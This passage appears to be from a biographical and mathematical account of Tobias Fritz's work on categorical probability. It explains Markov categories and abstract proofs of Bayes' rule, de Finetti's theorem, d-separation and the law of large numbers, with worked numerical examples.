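Fritz and Perrone proved that the result is the space of all probability distributions on *X* for which the expected distance between two random points is finite (with a mild regularity condition). This includes the Gaussian distributions. Earlier versions of the monad covered only spaces of bounded size, so they left the Gaussians out. The distance between two distributions in this space is the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The "colimit"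 in the title is the categorical term for how the sample spaces fit together.

The averaging rule also comes from samples, since *m* samples of *n* points each can be pooled into one sample of *mn* points. After proving that *PX* arises from samples, they needed no more measure theory to develop the monad.

They also showed that the spaces that allow consistent averaging of their own points are exactly the closed convex subsets of Banach spaces, which are complete vector spaces with a notion of length. This excludes all but trivial cases of the "possibilistic" convex spaces from Fritz's 2009 manuscript, because a compatible distance rules out mixtures that ignore the weights.

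Perrone, Fritz's doctoral student, was then at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, where he wrote the thesis *Categorical Probability and Stochastic Dominance in Metric Spaces*.

### The axioms of a Markov category

A probability monad yields Markov kernels, because a kernel from *X* to *Y* is a map from *X* to *PY*. In *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, Fritz (2019) instead took kernels as the basic notion and stated axioms for combining them, without specifying what a distribution is. He compared this approach to Euclid's geometry, which has axioms for points and lines, whereas Descartes defined both using coordinates.

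Conversations with Jürgen Jost and Hông Vân Lê prompted the paper, which Fritz described as a sort of follow-up to earlier work. Peter Golubtsov had studied nearly the same categories around 2000 under the name "categories of information transformers", and had defined conditional distributions in them. Brendan Fong had used them implicitly for Bayesian networks. Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs then stated the axioms in their present form in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams* (2017), calling the structures "affine CD-categories" (CD for copy and discard). Fritz wanted a catchier name and chose "Markov categories".

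A Markov category is a symmetric monoidal category with two extra arrows for every object *X*. One copies *X* into a pair *X* ⊗ *X*, and the other discards it, leaving the trivial object *I*, which carries no information. The axioms are:

- To make three copies, one may copy either of the first two copies again.
- Swapping two copies changes nothing.
- Copying and then discarding one copy changes nothing.
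- Copying or discarding a pair means copying or discarding each part.
- Running any process and discarding its output equals discarding its input.

For stochastic matrices, the last axiom means that each column sums to 1. The monoidal product is now the joint one, which the 2009 paper lacked. It gives outputs *x* and *y* the probability *f*(*x*|*a*) *g*(*y*|*b*) when the inputs are *a* and *b*. A distribution on *X* is an arrow from *I* to *X*, and discarding one part of a joint distribution gives the marginal distribution of the other.

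Fritz calls an arrow deterministic if running it once and copying the output gives the same result as copying the input and running it on each copy. The axioms do not require this of every arrow, and a coin toss is not deterministic. Tossing once and copying the result gives two heads or two tails, each with probability ½, whereas two tosses have four equally likely results. A stochastic matrix is deterministic exactly when every entry *q* satisfies *q*² = *q*, so all entries are 0 or 1 and the matrix is an ordinary function.

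Many other systems satisfy the axioms, including linear maps with added Gaussian noise, Markov kernels between arbitrary measurable spaces, and functions with several possible outputs but no probabilities. Any theorem proved from the axioms holds in all of them.

### Bayes' rule and conditional independence

An arrow *f* from *A* to *X* ⊗ *Y* has a conditional if one can produce its two outputs in sequence, first *x* from *a*, and then *y* from copies of *x* and *a*:

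$$f(x,y|a)=f_{|X}(y|x,a)\,f(x|a).$$

Bayes' rule is the case in which *x* is the evidence and *y* the hypothesis. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and for 5% of those who do not. The prior is an arrow from *I* to {ill, healthy}, and the test is a stochastic matrix from {ill, healthy} to {positive, negative}. Drawing a person's state from the prior, copying it and feeding one copy to the test gives a joint distribution:

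| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0090 | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0010 |
| Healthy | 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 | 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 |
| Total | 0.0585 | 0.9415 |

Dividing each column by its total gives the conditional, a stochastic matrix from test results back to states:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.154&0.001\\0.846&0.999\end{pmatrix}.$$

Someone who tests positive therefore has the disease with probability 0.0090/0.0585, or about 15.4%.

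If the test also had an "error" result that never occurred, the division would be 0/0, and any distribution could fill that column. So conditionals are not unique. Fritz proved that if they were always unique, any two arrows with the same start and end would be equal, which would make the category useless for probability. He therefore used almost-sure equality, which he generalized from Cho and Jacobs. Two arrows *f* and *g* are almost surely equal with respect to *p* if one cannot tell them apart by drawing *x* from *p*, keeping a copy and applying *f* or *g* to the other copy. For finite sets, this means that *f* and *g* agree on every input with positive probability. Any two conditionals of the same joint distribution are almost surely equal.

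Conditional independence can also be defined in terms of copying. In a joint distribution of *x*, *w* and *y*, *x* and *y* are independent given *w* if one can produce the distribution by drawing *w*, copying it, and generating *x* from one copy and *y* from the other. If the person above takes the test twice, with separate errors, the results are independent given the person's state. Two positive results then raise the probability of disease to 0.0081/(0.0081 + 0.002475), about 77%. Robert Spekkens pointed out to Fritz that deleting the wires for *w* from the string diagram splits it into separate pieces.

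When Cho and Jacobs treated conditional independence, they assumed that conditionals exist. Fritz dropped the assumption, which matters because conditionals can fail to exist for general measurable spaces. They do exist for finite sets, Gaussian processes and standard Borel spaces, a well-behaved class that includes the real line. Fritz had originally wanted to axiomatize conditioning, but he gave that up for lack of suitable axioms and was surprised that most of the paper didn't need conditioning.

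### Three theorems of statistics

A statistical model is an arrow *p* from a parameter θ to data *x*, and a statistic *s* is a deterministic arrow that summarizes the data. The statistic is sufficient if a single recipe, the same for every θ, can generate new data from *s*(*x*) alone so that the new data and *s*(*x*) have the same joint distribution as the original data and *s*(*x*). For three tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient. If it is 2, the recipe is to pick HHT, HTH or THH with equal probability, whatever the bias.

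Fritz proved abstract versions of three classical theorems about such statistics.

**Fisher–Neyman.** A statistic is sufficient exactly when some recipe generates data with the right distribution for every θ and almost surely reproduces the value of the statistic. For finite sets this recovers the textbook criterion

$$p(x|\theta)=g_\theta(s(x))\,h(x).$$

In the coin example with *k* heads, *g* is θ^*k*(1 − θ)^(3−*k*) and *h* is 1. The theorem needs an extra axiom, strict positivity. Under this axiom, if the final result of a two-stage process is almost surely deterministic, then the intermediate value is almost surely independent of the final result, given the input. Ordinary probability satisfies the axiom, even on measurable spaces without conditionals, but the axiom fails for negative probabilities. Fritz left open whether his theorem also yields the general measure-theoretic version.

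Basu's theorem is that a complete sufficient statistic is independent of every ancillary statistic. A statistic is ancillary if its distribution doesn't depend on θ. It is complete if any two ways of processing it that give the same output distribution for every θ are almost surely equal. For example, if two measurements of a length have independent Gaussian errors with the same known variance, their average is complete and sufficient and their difference is ancillary, so they are independent. To prove the theorem, one generates new data from the sufficient statistic and computes the ancillary statistic from them. The result has the same distribution for every θ, so one could get the same output distribution by ignoring the sufficient statistic and drawing from that fixed distribution. By completeness, these two procedures are almost surely equal, so the sufficient statistic carries no information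 about the ancillary one. The theorem holds in every Markov category, with no further axiom.

A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it, almost surely, from any other sufficient statistic. Bahadur's theorem is that a complete sufficient statistic is minimal if a minimal one exists. Fritz's version needs strict positivity, and he left open which Markov categories guarantee that a minimal sufficient statistic exists.

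He did not regard the framework as finished, and wrote that some details would "almost surely be subject to revision".

### Infinitely many variables

The 2019 paper deals with finitely many variables at a time, but much of probability theory is about infinite sequences, which Fritz took up with Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel of the University of Copenhagen. Their paper gives Fritz's address as the Perimeter Institute. He had done part of the 2019 paper at the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig, so he evidently returned to Perimeter after a post in Leipzig.

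In ordinary probability, Kolmogorov's extension theorem constructs a joint distribution of infinitely many variables from the joint distributions of finite sets of them. These finite distributions must be compatible, meaning that discarding variables from a larger set always gives the distribution of the smaller set. Under suitable conditions, exactly one distribution of the whole infinite family then has them as its marginals. Fritz and Rischel (2019), in *Infinite products and zero-one laws in categorical probability*, turned this theorem into a definition. They defined an infinite product as an object whose incoming arrows correspond exactly to compatible families of arrows into the finite products. The correspondence must still hold when one more factor is added, and the arrows that discard all but finitely many variables must be deterministic.

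Countable products of this kind exist for standard Borel spaces but not for sets with multivalued functions, which specify only which outcomes are possible. For example, the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s has the same finite marginals as the set of sequences with at least one 1, because any finite string can begin a sequence in either set. The finite marginals therefore don't determine the set of infinite sequences.

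The zero-one laws give conditions under which an event that depends on an infinite sequence of random variables has probability 0 or 1. In Kolmogorov's law, the variables are independent, and the event is independent of any finite number of them. One such event is the proportion of heads in an infinite series of coin tosses converging to a limit, since the first thousand tosses don't affect whether it converges.

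In the categorical proof, let *t* be a deterministic function of the whole sequence that is independent of every finite part, such as the answer to whether the event occurs. Finite parts determine the joint distribution, so *t* is independent of the whole sequence. Since *t* is a function of the sequence, it is also independent of itself and must be deterministic. For the event's probability *q*, this means *q* = *q*², so *q* is 0 or 1.

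The law of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage covers events that Kolmogorov's misses. Consider whether a random walk returns to its starting point infinitely often. Changing the first step can change the answer, but reordering finitely many steps cannot. The Hewitt–Savage law applies to such events if the steps are independent and have the same distribution. Fritz and Rischel proved it as follows:

1. Reordering finitely many terms changes neither the distribution of the sequence nor *t*, so it leaves their joint distribution unchanged.
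2. The same is true of selecting an infinite subsequence, because on any finite set of positions a selection looks like a finite reordering.
3. Computing *t* from only the odd-numbered terms therefore almost surely gives the same answer as computing it from the full sequence, and so does computing it from only the even-numbered terms.
4. The odd and even terms are independent, so *t* is again independent of itself.

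The third step needs an axiom called causality. If replacing one late process with another does not change how its result correlates with an intermediate value, the replacement must also not change how the result correlates with anything earlier. Every Markov category with conditionals satisfies the axiom, and so do Markov kernels between general measurable spaces.

For standard Borel spaces, these theorems reproduce the classical laws. Kolmogorov's original law holds more generally, for all measurable spaces, and Fritz and Rischel left open whether any Markov category yields it in full. But their version also applies outside probability. In a Markov category built from topological spaces, it concerns continuous functions of infinitely many inputs with values in a Hausdorff space, where distinct points have separate neighbourhoods. Such a function is constant if changing finitely many inputs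 never changes its value. The Hewitt–Savage law has no counterpart there, because causality fails.

### The 2020 workshop

Fritz, Perrone and Lucyshyn-Wright announced the online workshop of June 2020 together. Lucyshyn-Wright had worked on distribution monads and had discussed the sample construction with the other two. That year Fritz also gave a lecture on categorical probability, called *Probability and statistics as a theory of information flow*, to the category theory seminar at UNAM, the National Autonomous University of Mexico.

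## Categorical probability at Innsbruck, 2020 to 2026

When Fritz took up his tenure-track post in autumn 2020, he had proved a handful of classical theorems from the axioms of Markov categories. Over the next six years, he and his collaborators worked out how much more of probability theory one can derive this way.

### The project and its aims

The FWF supported this work with €279,972 through the project "Probability and Statistics with Markov Categories", which Fritz led from October 2022 to November 2025. The project summary emphasizes the law of large numbers, because any proposed foundation of probability has to reproduce it. Fritz also wanted versions of de Finetti's theorem for distributions with less symmetry, and he hoped eventually to prove results that nobody had obtained with measure theory.

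Tomáš Gonda was the partner in Innsbruck. The international participants included Perrone (by then at Oxford), Rischel (at Strathclyde) and Wendong Liang, who had been a research intern with Fritz in 2021. FWF lists 17 publications, but it counts several preprints twice and includes the habilitation thesis.

In the final report, Fritz calls a new abstract law of large numbers the main result and highlights a new proof of the Aldous–Hoover theorem. He adds that more researchers now use Markov categories, including computer scientists who work on the semantics of probabilistic programming languages and, increasingly, on machine learning.

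### De Finetti's theorem

A random sequence is exchangeable if reordering finitely many terms leaves its distribution unchanged. Suppose someone draws a coin from the earlier bag, with its 20% and 60% chances of heads, and then tosses it forever. The probability of two heads followed by a tail is

$$\tfrac12(0.2^2\times 0.8)+\tfrac12(0.6^2\times 0.4)=0.088,$$

and it is the same if the tail comes first or second. The tosses are exchangeable but not independent. A head on the first toss makes the 60% coin more likely, which raises the chance of a second head from 40% to 50%. Only when one knows which coin it is are the tosses independent.

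Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of tosses behaves like this one, with a bias that is random but stays fixed from toss to toss. For general outcomes, the theorem is that

$$p(S_1\times\dots\times S_n)=\int q(S_1)\cdots q(S_n)\,\mu(dq),$$

where the left side is the probability that the first *n* terms fall in the sets *S*₁, …, *Sₙ*, and μ is a distribution over distributions. In the example, μ gives each coin probability ½. The sequence has to be infinite. Drawing both balls from an urn with one red and one black ball is exchangeable, but no mixture of independent draws rules out getting the same colour twice.

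De Finetti thought of probabilities as degrees of belief, not as properties of coins. His theorem shows that someone with this view can still reason about a coin's "unknown bias" if they believe that the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

Fritz, Gonda and Perrone (2021), in *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability*, proved the theorem for every Markov category with three further properties:

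- Conditionals exist.
- Every object *X* has an object *PX* of distributions on it. Arrows from *A* to *X* then correspond to deterministic arrows from *A* to *PX*, in a way that respects almost-sure equality.
- Countably infinite products exist, in the sense that Fritz and Rischel had defined for the zero-one laws.

The proof runs as follows:

1. Leaving out some of the terms does not change the distribution of an exchangeable sequence, as in the proof of the Hewitt–Savage law.
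2. Take the conditional of the first term given all the later ones. In the example, the later tosses almost surely reveal the coin, so this conditional gives heads a probability of either 0.2 or 0.6.
3. Reordering finitely many of the later terms almost surely leaves the conditional unchanged. Now rewrite it as a deterministic arrow into *PX*. A separate proposition shows that if reordering doesn't affect such an arrow, then dropping the first of its inputs doesn't either. By repetition, the conditional depends only on the tail of the sequence, however late the tail begins.
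4. One can therefore generate the first term from the tail, the second term from the same tail by the same rule, and so on. Given the tail, the terms are independent and have the same distribution.
5. The deterministic arrow turns the random tail into a random distribution on *X*, and μ is the distribution of that.

Standard Borel spaces have all three properties, so the classical theorem follows for them. Finite sets don't have all three, because even a single coin has infinitely many possible biases. The abstract version also covers exchangeable sequences that depend on a parameter, and shows that μ can be chosen to depend measurably on it. As far as Fritz and colleagues knew, this was new.

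In the classical theorem μ is unique, but they could not prove this from their axioms. Sean Moss and Perrone proved it in 2022 using a stronger assumption about *PX*, which amounts to requiring that any two distributions can be distinguished from infinitely many samples.

### Comparing experiments

The objects *PX* come from a 2020 paper by Fritz, Gonda, Perrone and Rischel. Its main theorem is an abstract version of a result by David Blackwell, Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein on when one experiment is at least as informative as another. In the earlier medical example, a positive test raises the probability of disease from 1% to 15.4%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.11%. If a careless clerk reverses one result in ten, the two probabilities become 5.6% and 0.21%, which are closer together. The theorem is that, in general, one experiment can simulate another exactly when its posterior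 probabilities are more spread out, in a precise sense.

### Reading independence from a diagram

Andreas Klingler wrote his master's thesis, *The Causal Compatibility Problem in Categorical Probability*, under Fritz's supervision in 2022, according to Universität Innsbruck. The problem is to decide whether a given network of causes could have produced a joint distribution. In the standard approach, the network is a directed acyclic graph, and a criterion called d-separation determines which variables must be independent given which others. To apply it, one checks every path between two variables, with different rules for different patterns of arrows.

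Fritz and Klingler (2022), in *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability*, built on Spekkens's remark about deleting wires and replaced the graph with a string diagram and the rules with a test of connectedness. To check whether *Z* separates *X* from *Y*, one discards all other variables, removes the wire *Z* and sees whether *X* and *Y* are still connected.

Take the two noisy channels from Fritz's category of stochastic matrices. A random bit *X* goes through channel *A* and comes out as *Z*, which goes through channel *B* and comes out as *Y*. Each dot is a copy, because *X* and *Z* are both observed and passed on:

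```
With Z:       [p]──●──[A]──●──[B]── Y
                   │       │
                   X       Z

Z removed:    [p]──●──[A]     [B]── Y
                   │
                   X
```

Removing the wire *Z* splits the diagram into two pieces, so *X* and *Y* are independent given *Z*. When *Z* is unknown, *Y* is 0 with probability 0.67 if *X* is 0 and 0.46 if *X* is 1, so *X* carries information about *Y*. But once *Z* is known to be 0, *Y* is 0 with probability 0.7 whatever *X* is.

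The collider, a pattern in which two causes share an effect, usually confuses students. Let *X* and *Y* be separate coin tosses, and let *Z* record whether they match. If nobody looks at *Z*, one discards it. The box that compares the coins then disappears, by the axiom that discarding a process's output equals discarding its input, and *X* and *Y* are left disconnected. If *Z* is known, one removes only its wire, so the box still connects *X* and *Y*. This is the right result, because anyone who knows whether the coins match can infer one from the other. The axiom therefore handles colliders without the special clause that classical d-separation needs.

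The main theorem applies to any Markov category with conditionals and any diagram in which every wire is observed and no box occurs twice. A distribution fits the diagram exactly when it has all the independences that come from disconnection. It is enough to check that each box's outputs are independent, given its inputs, of everything that is not downstream of the box. Fritz and Klingler then rebuild the diagram one box at a time.

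One proof therefore covers discrete variables, continuous variables, and networks that specify only which outcomes are possible. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023. It leaves open the case where a box occurs several times, as in a Markov decision process, where the same rule determines the next state at every step.

The requirement that every wire be observed excludes the networks from Fritz's work on nonlocality. In the triangle, the shared sources are hidden, so no two outputs ever become disconnected. Disconnection therefore gives no conditions on the distribution, although Fritz's entropy inequality shows that some distributions are impossible. These problems need other methods, such as the inflation technique.

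### The law of large numbers

If one tosses a coin forever, the proportion of heads almost surely converges to the probability of heads. Stating this in a Markov category requires expressing the limit without numbers or distances. In *Empirical Measures and Strong Laws of Large Numbers in Categorical Probability* (2025), Fritz, Gonda, Antonio Lorenzin, Perrone and Areeb Shah Mohammed did so with a single arrow from infinite sequences to outcomes, which they call empirical sampling. It takes a sequence and returns a random outcome, with probabilities equal to the long-run frequencies in the sequence. If 60% of the terms are heads in the long run, it returns heads with probability 0.6. The journal version came out in May 2026. Lorenzin also had support from Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA.

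Not every sequence has long-run frequencies. If blocks of heads and blocks of tails alternate and each block is twice as long as the one before, the proportion of heads swings between about ⅓ and ⅔ forever. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, every number has frequency 0, so the frequencies don't add up to 1. Empirical sampling must therefore be undefined for some inputs. Markov categories don't allow this, so the paper develops "quasi-Markov categories", which do. A more abstract definition could give every sequence of coin tosses a limit, but the theorem would then no longer establish ordinary convergence.

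Real numbers raise another difficulty. In a typical random sequence of reals no value occurs twice, so each value has frequency 0, while the set of all values in the sequence has frequency 1. No probability distribution fits both facts. The definition for real numbers therefore uses only the frequencies of intervals and requires them to converge uniformly. The definition is somewhat arbitrary. For example, it accepts the sequence −1, −½, −⅓, … but not 1, ½, ⅓, ….

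Empirical sampling has to satisfy two axioms:

- **Permutation invariance.** Reordering finitely many terms of the input makes no difference.
- **Empirical adequacy.** If the input is exchangeable, then repeated empirical sampling from it gives a new sequence with the same distribution as the old one.

In the example of the bag of coins, someone draws a coin and tosses it forever. The proportion of heads will be 0.2 or 0.6. They then make a new coin with that bias and toss it forever. The second axiom means that a person who sees only one of the two sequences cannot tell which it is.

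Given some technical assumptions about the category, the law of large numbers now needs only a short argument. Let "sample" be the arrow that turns a distribution into an infinite sequence of independent draws, and let "record" be the arrow that turns a sequence into its empirical distribution. By empirical adequacy, sampling, recording and sampling again has the same effect as sampling once. Since different distributions give different random sequences, one can cancel the last sampling, which leaves

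$$\text{record}\circ\text{sample}=\text{identity}.$$

So if the draws come from *p*, the recorded distribution is *p*. Because this outcome is not random, another axiom, positivity, implies that it is independent of the sequence. Almost every sequence therefore has *p* as its empirical distribution.

For real numbers, this is the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem: the proportion of terms that are at most *t* converges to the probability of a value at most *t*, uniformly in *t*. Taking averages on both sides gives the strong law of large numbers for variables with a finite mean. This step needs a stricter definition of empirical sampling, because rare large values can change the average without affecting the limiting frequencies. For example, let the *n*-th term be *n* + 1 if *n* is a power of 2, and 1 otherwise. The value 1 then has limiting frequency 1, but the running average keeps moving between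 2 and nearly 3.

The same assumptions also yield a version of de Finetti's theorem with a unique μ. This version does not replace the 2021 theorem, because empirical adequacy already includes the conditional independence that the earlier proof had to establish.

In the final report to FWF, Fritz writes that the axioms give, for the first time, the conditions under which it is meaningful to form relative frequencies. Although the axioms are new, Fritz and colleagues mention that Tim Austin and Dmitry Panchenko considered empirical distributions of infinite sequences in a similar spirit in 2014.

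### Tables, hidden states and quantum systems

The Aldous–Hoover theorem extends de Finetti's theorem from sequences to infinite tables. Chen, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *The Aldous-Hoover Theorem in Categorical Probability*, explain it with a chess tournament in which every player from an infinite American team plays every player from an infinite European team. Someone who knows only which team each player belongs to has no reason to treat players on the same team differently, so reordering the rows or columns of the table of results does not change its distribution.

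The theorem implies that one can simulate such a table in three steps. The first step draws the external factors that affect all games, such as the venue. The second draws a rating for each player, which depends only on those factors and the player's team. The third draws the result of each game from the two players' ratings and the external factors.

Leihao Chen of the University of Amsterdam, Fritz, Gonda, Klingler and Lorenzin proved this for Markov categories with conditionals, infinite products and a new property they call the Cauchy–Schwarz axiom. The 2021 proof of de Finetti's theorem had to turn a random arrow into a deterministic one before passing from reordering terms to dropping them. The new axiom allows this step for random arrows directly, which removes the need for the objects *PX* in that proof. Chen and colleagues also give a second proof of the Aldous–Hoover theorem using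 d-separation, and they expect this proof to be easier to extend to tables with more dimensions.

They obtained variants that, as far as they know, are new even for standard Borel spaces. Together with the parametric version of de Finetti's theorem, these are the clearest examples so far of the new results about ordinary probability that Fritz had hoped for. But they extend known theorems, and he still describes more complex statements about symmetric distributions as future work.

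*Hidden Markov Models and the Bayes Filter in Categorical Probability* (2024), of which Fritz is a co-author, is closer to practical statistics. In a hidden Markov model, a state that nobody sees changes at random and produces a noisy observation at each step. A Bayes filter keeps track of the probabilities of the current state. Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, changes according to channel *A*, and is then observed through channel *B*. After the change it is 0 with probability 0.55. If the observation is 0, Bayes' rule raises this to

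$$\frac{0.55\times 0.7}{0.55\times 0.7+0.45\times 0.4}\approx 0.68,$$

and the next step starts from there. The paper expresses this recursion as a string diagram, and does the same for smoothing, which uses later observations to improve estimates of earlier states. For Gaussian variables, the abstract filter becomes the Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation.

With Lorenzin, Fritz also returned to quantum theory. Markov categories do not apply to it directly, because no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. Arthur Parzygnat had dealt with this by keeping a copying arrow for calculations without treating it as a physical process. In *Involutive Markov categories and the quantum de Finetti theorem* (2023), Fritz and Lorenzin give a framework equivalent to Parzygnat's that they consider simpler and more practical. They use it to prove a quantum de Finetti theorem for both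 the minimal and the maximal tensor product of C∗-algebras, the two products central to Fritz's 2010 paper on Tsirelson's problem. In 2025 they released a further preprint, *Categories of abstract and noncommutative measurable spaces*.

### Machine code and high-level languages

In the project summary, Fritz calls Kolmogorov's axioms a "perfectly adequate foundation" that can become hard to use on complex problems. He therefore likens measure theory to machine code and Markov categories to a high-level language.

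But for continuous variables, the categorical approach still depends on measure theory. The arrows between standard Borel spaces are measure-theoretic kernels, and the existence of conditionals is a theorem of measure theory. The law of large numbers is the hardest case, and there the axioms move much of the analytic work elsewhere without removing it. The paper's abstract proofs take up less than ten pages, but the proof that the real numbers have an empirical sampling arrow at all takes long appendices, with estimates much like those in the usual proofs of the law. The appendices avoid the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem because using it would make the argument circular.

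Fritz doesn't dispute this dependence on measure theory. He and his co-authors write that it is needed only to check that the axioms hold, and in the abstract of his Augsburg talk he presents the two approaches as complementary. Their answer works well when many theorems share an axiom. Once someone has proved that standard Borel spaces have conditionals, anyone can use that result for de Finetti's theorem, d-separation, the Aldous–Hoover theorem and the Bayes filter. The answer is weaker for empirical sampling, which so far supports one group of closely related theorems, though Fritz and his co-authors expect it to help with ergodic theory too. The objection doesn't apply to finite sets or networks of possibilities, where checking the axioms takes only sums or logic.

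Fritz has sometimes described the aim more ambitiously. The 2021 paper on de Finetti's theorem introduces categorical probability as a framework for a foundation of probability, and the project summary describes a new approach to the foundations. Markov categories are not a foundation for continuous probability if a foundation has to construct its objects from nothing. Chen and colleagues make the more careful claim that the axioms describe how probabilities behave and leave open what they are.
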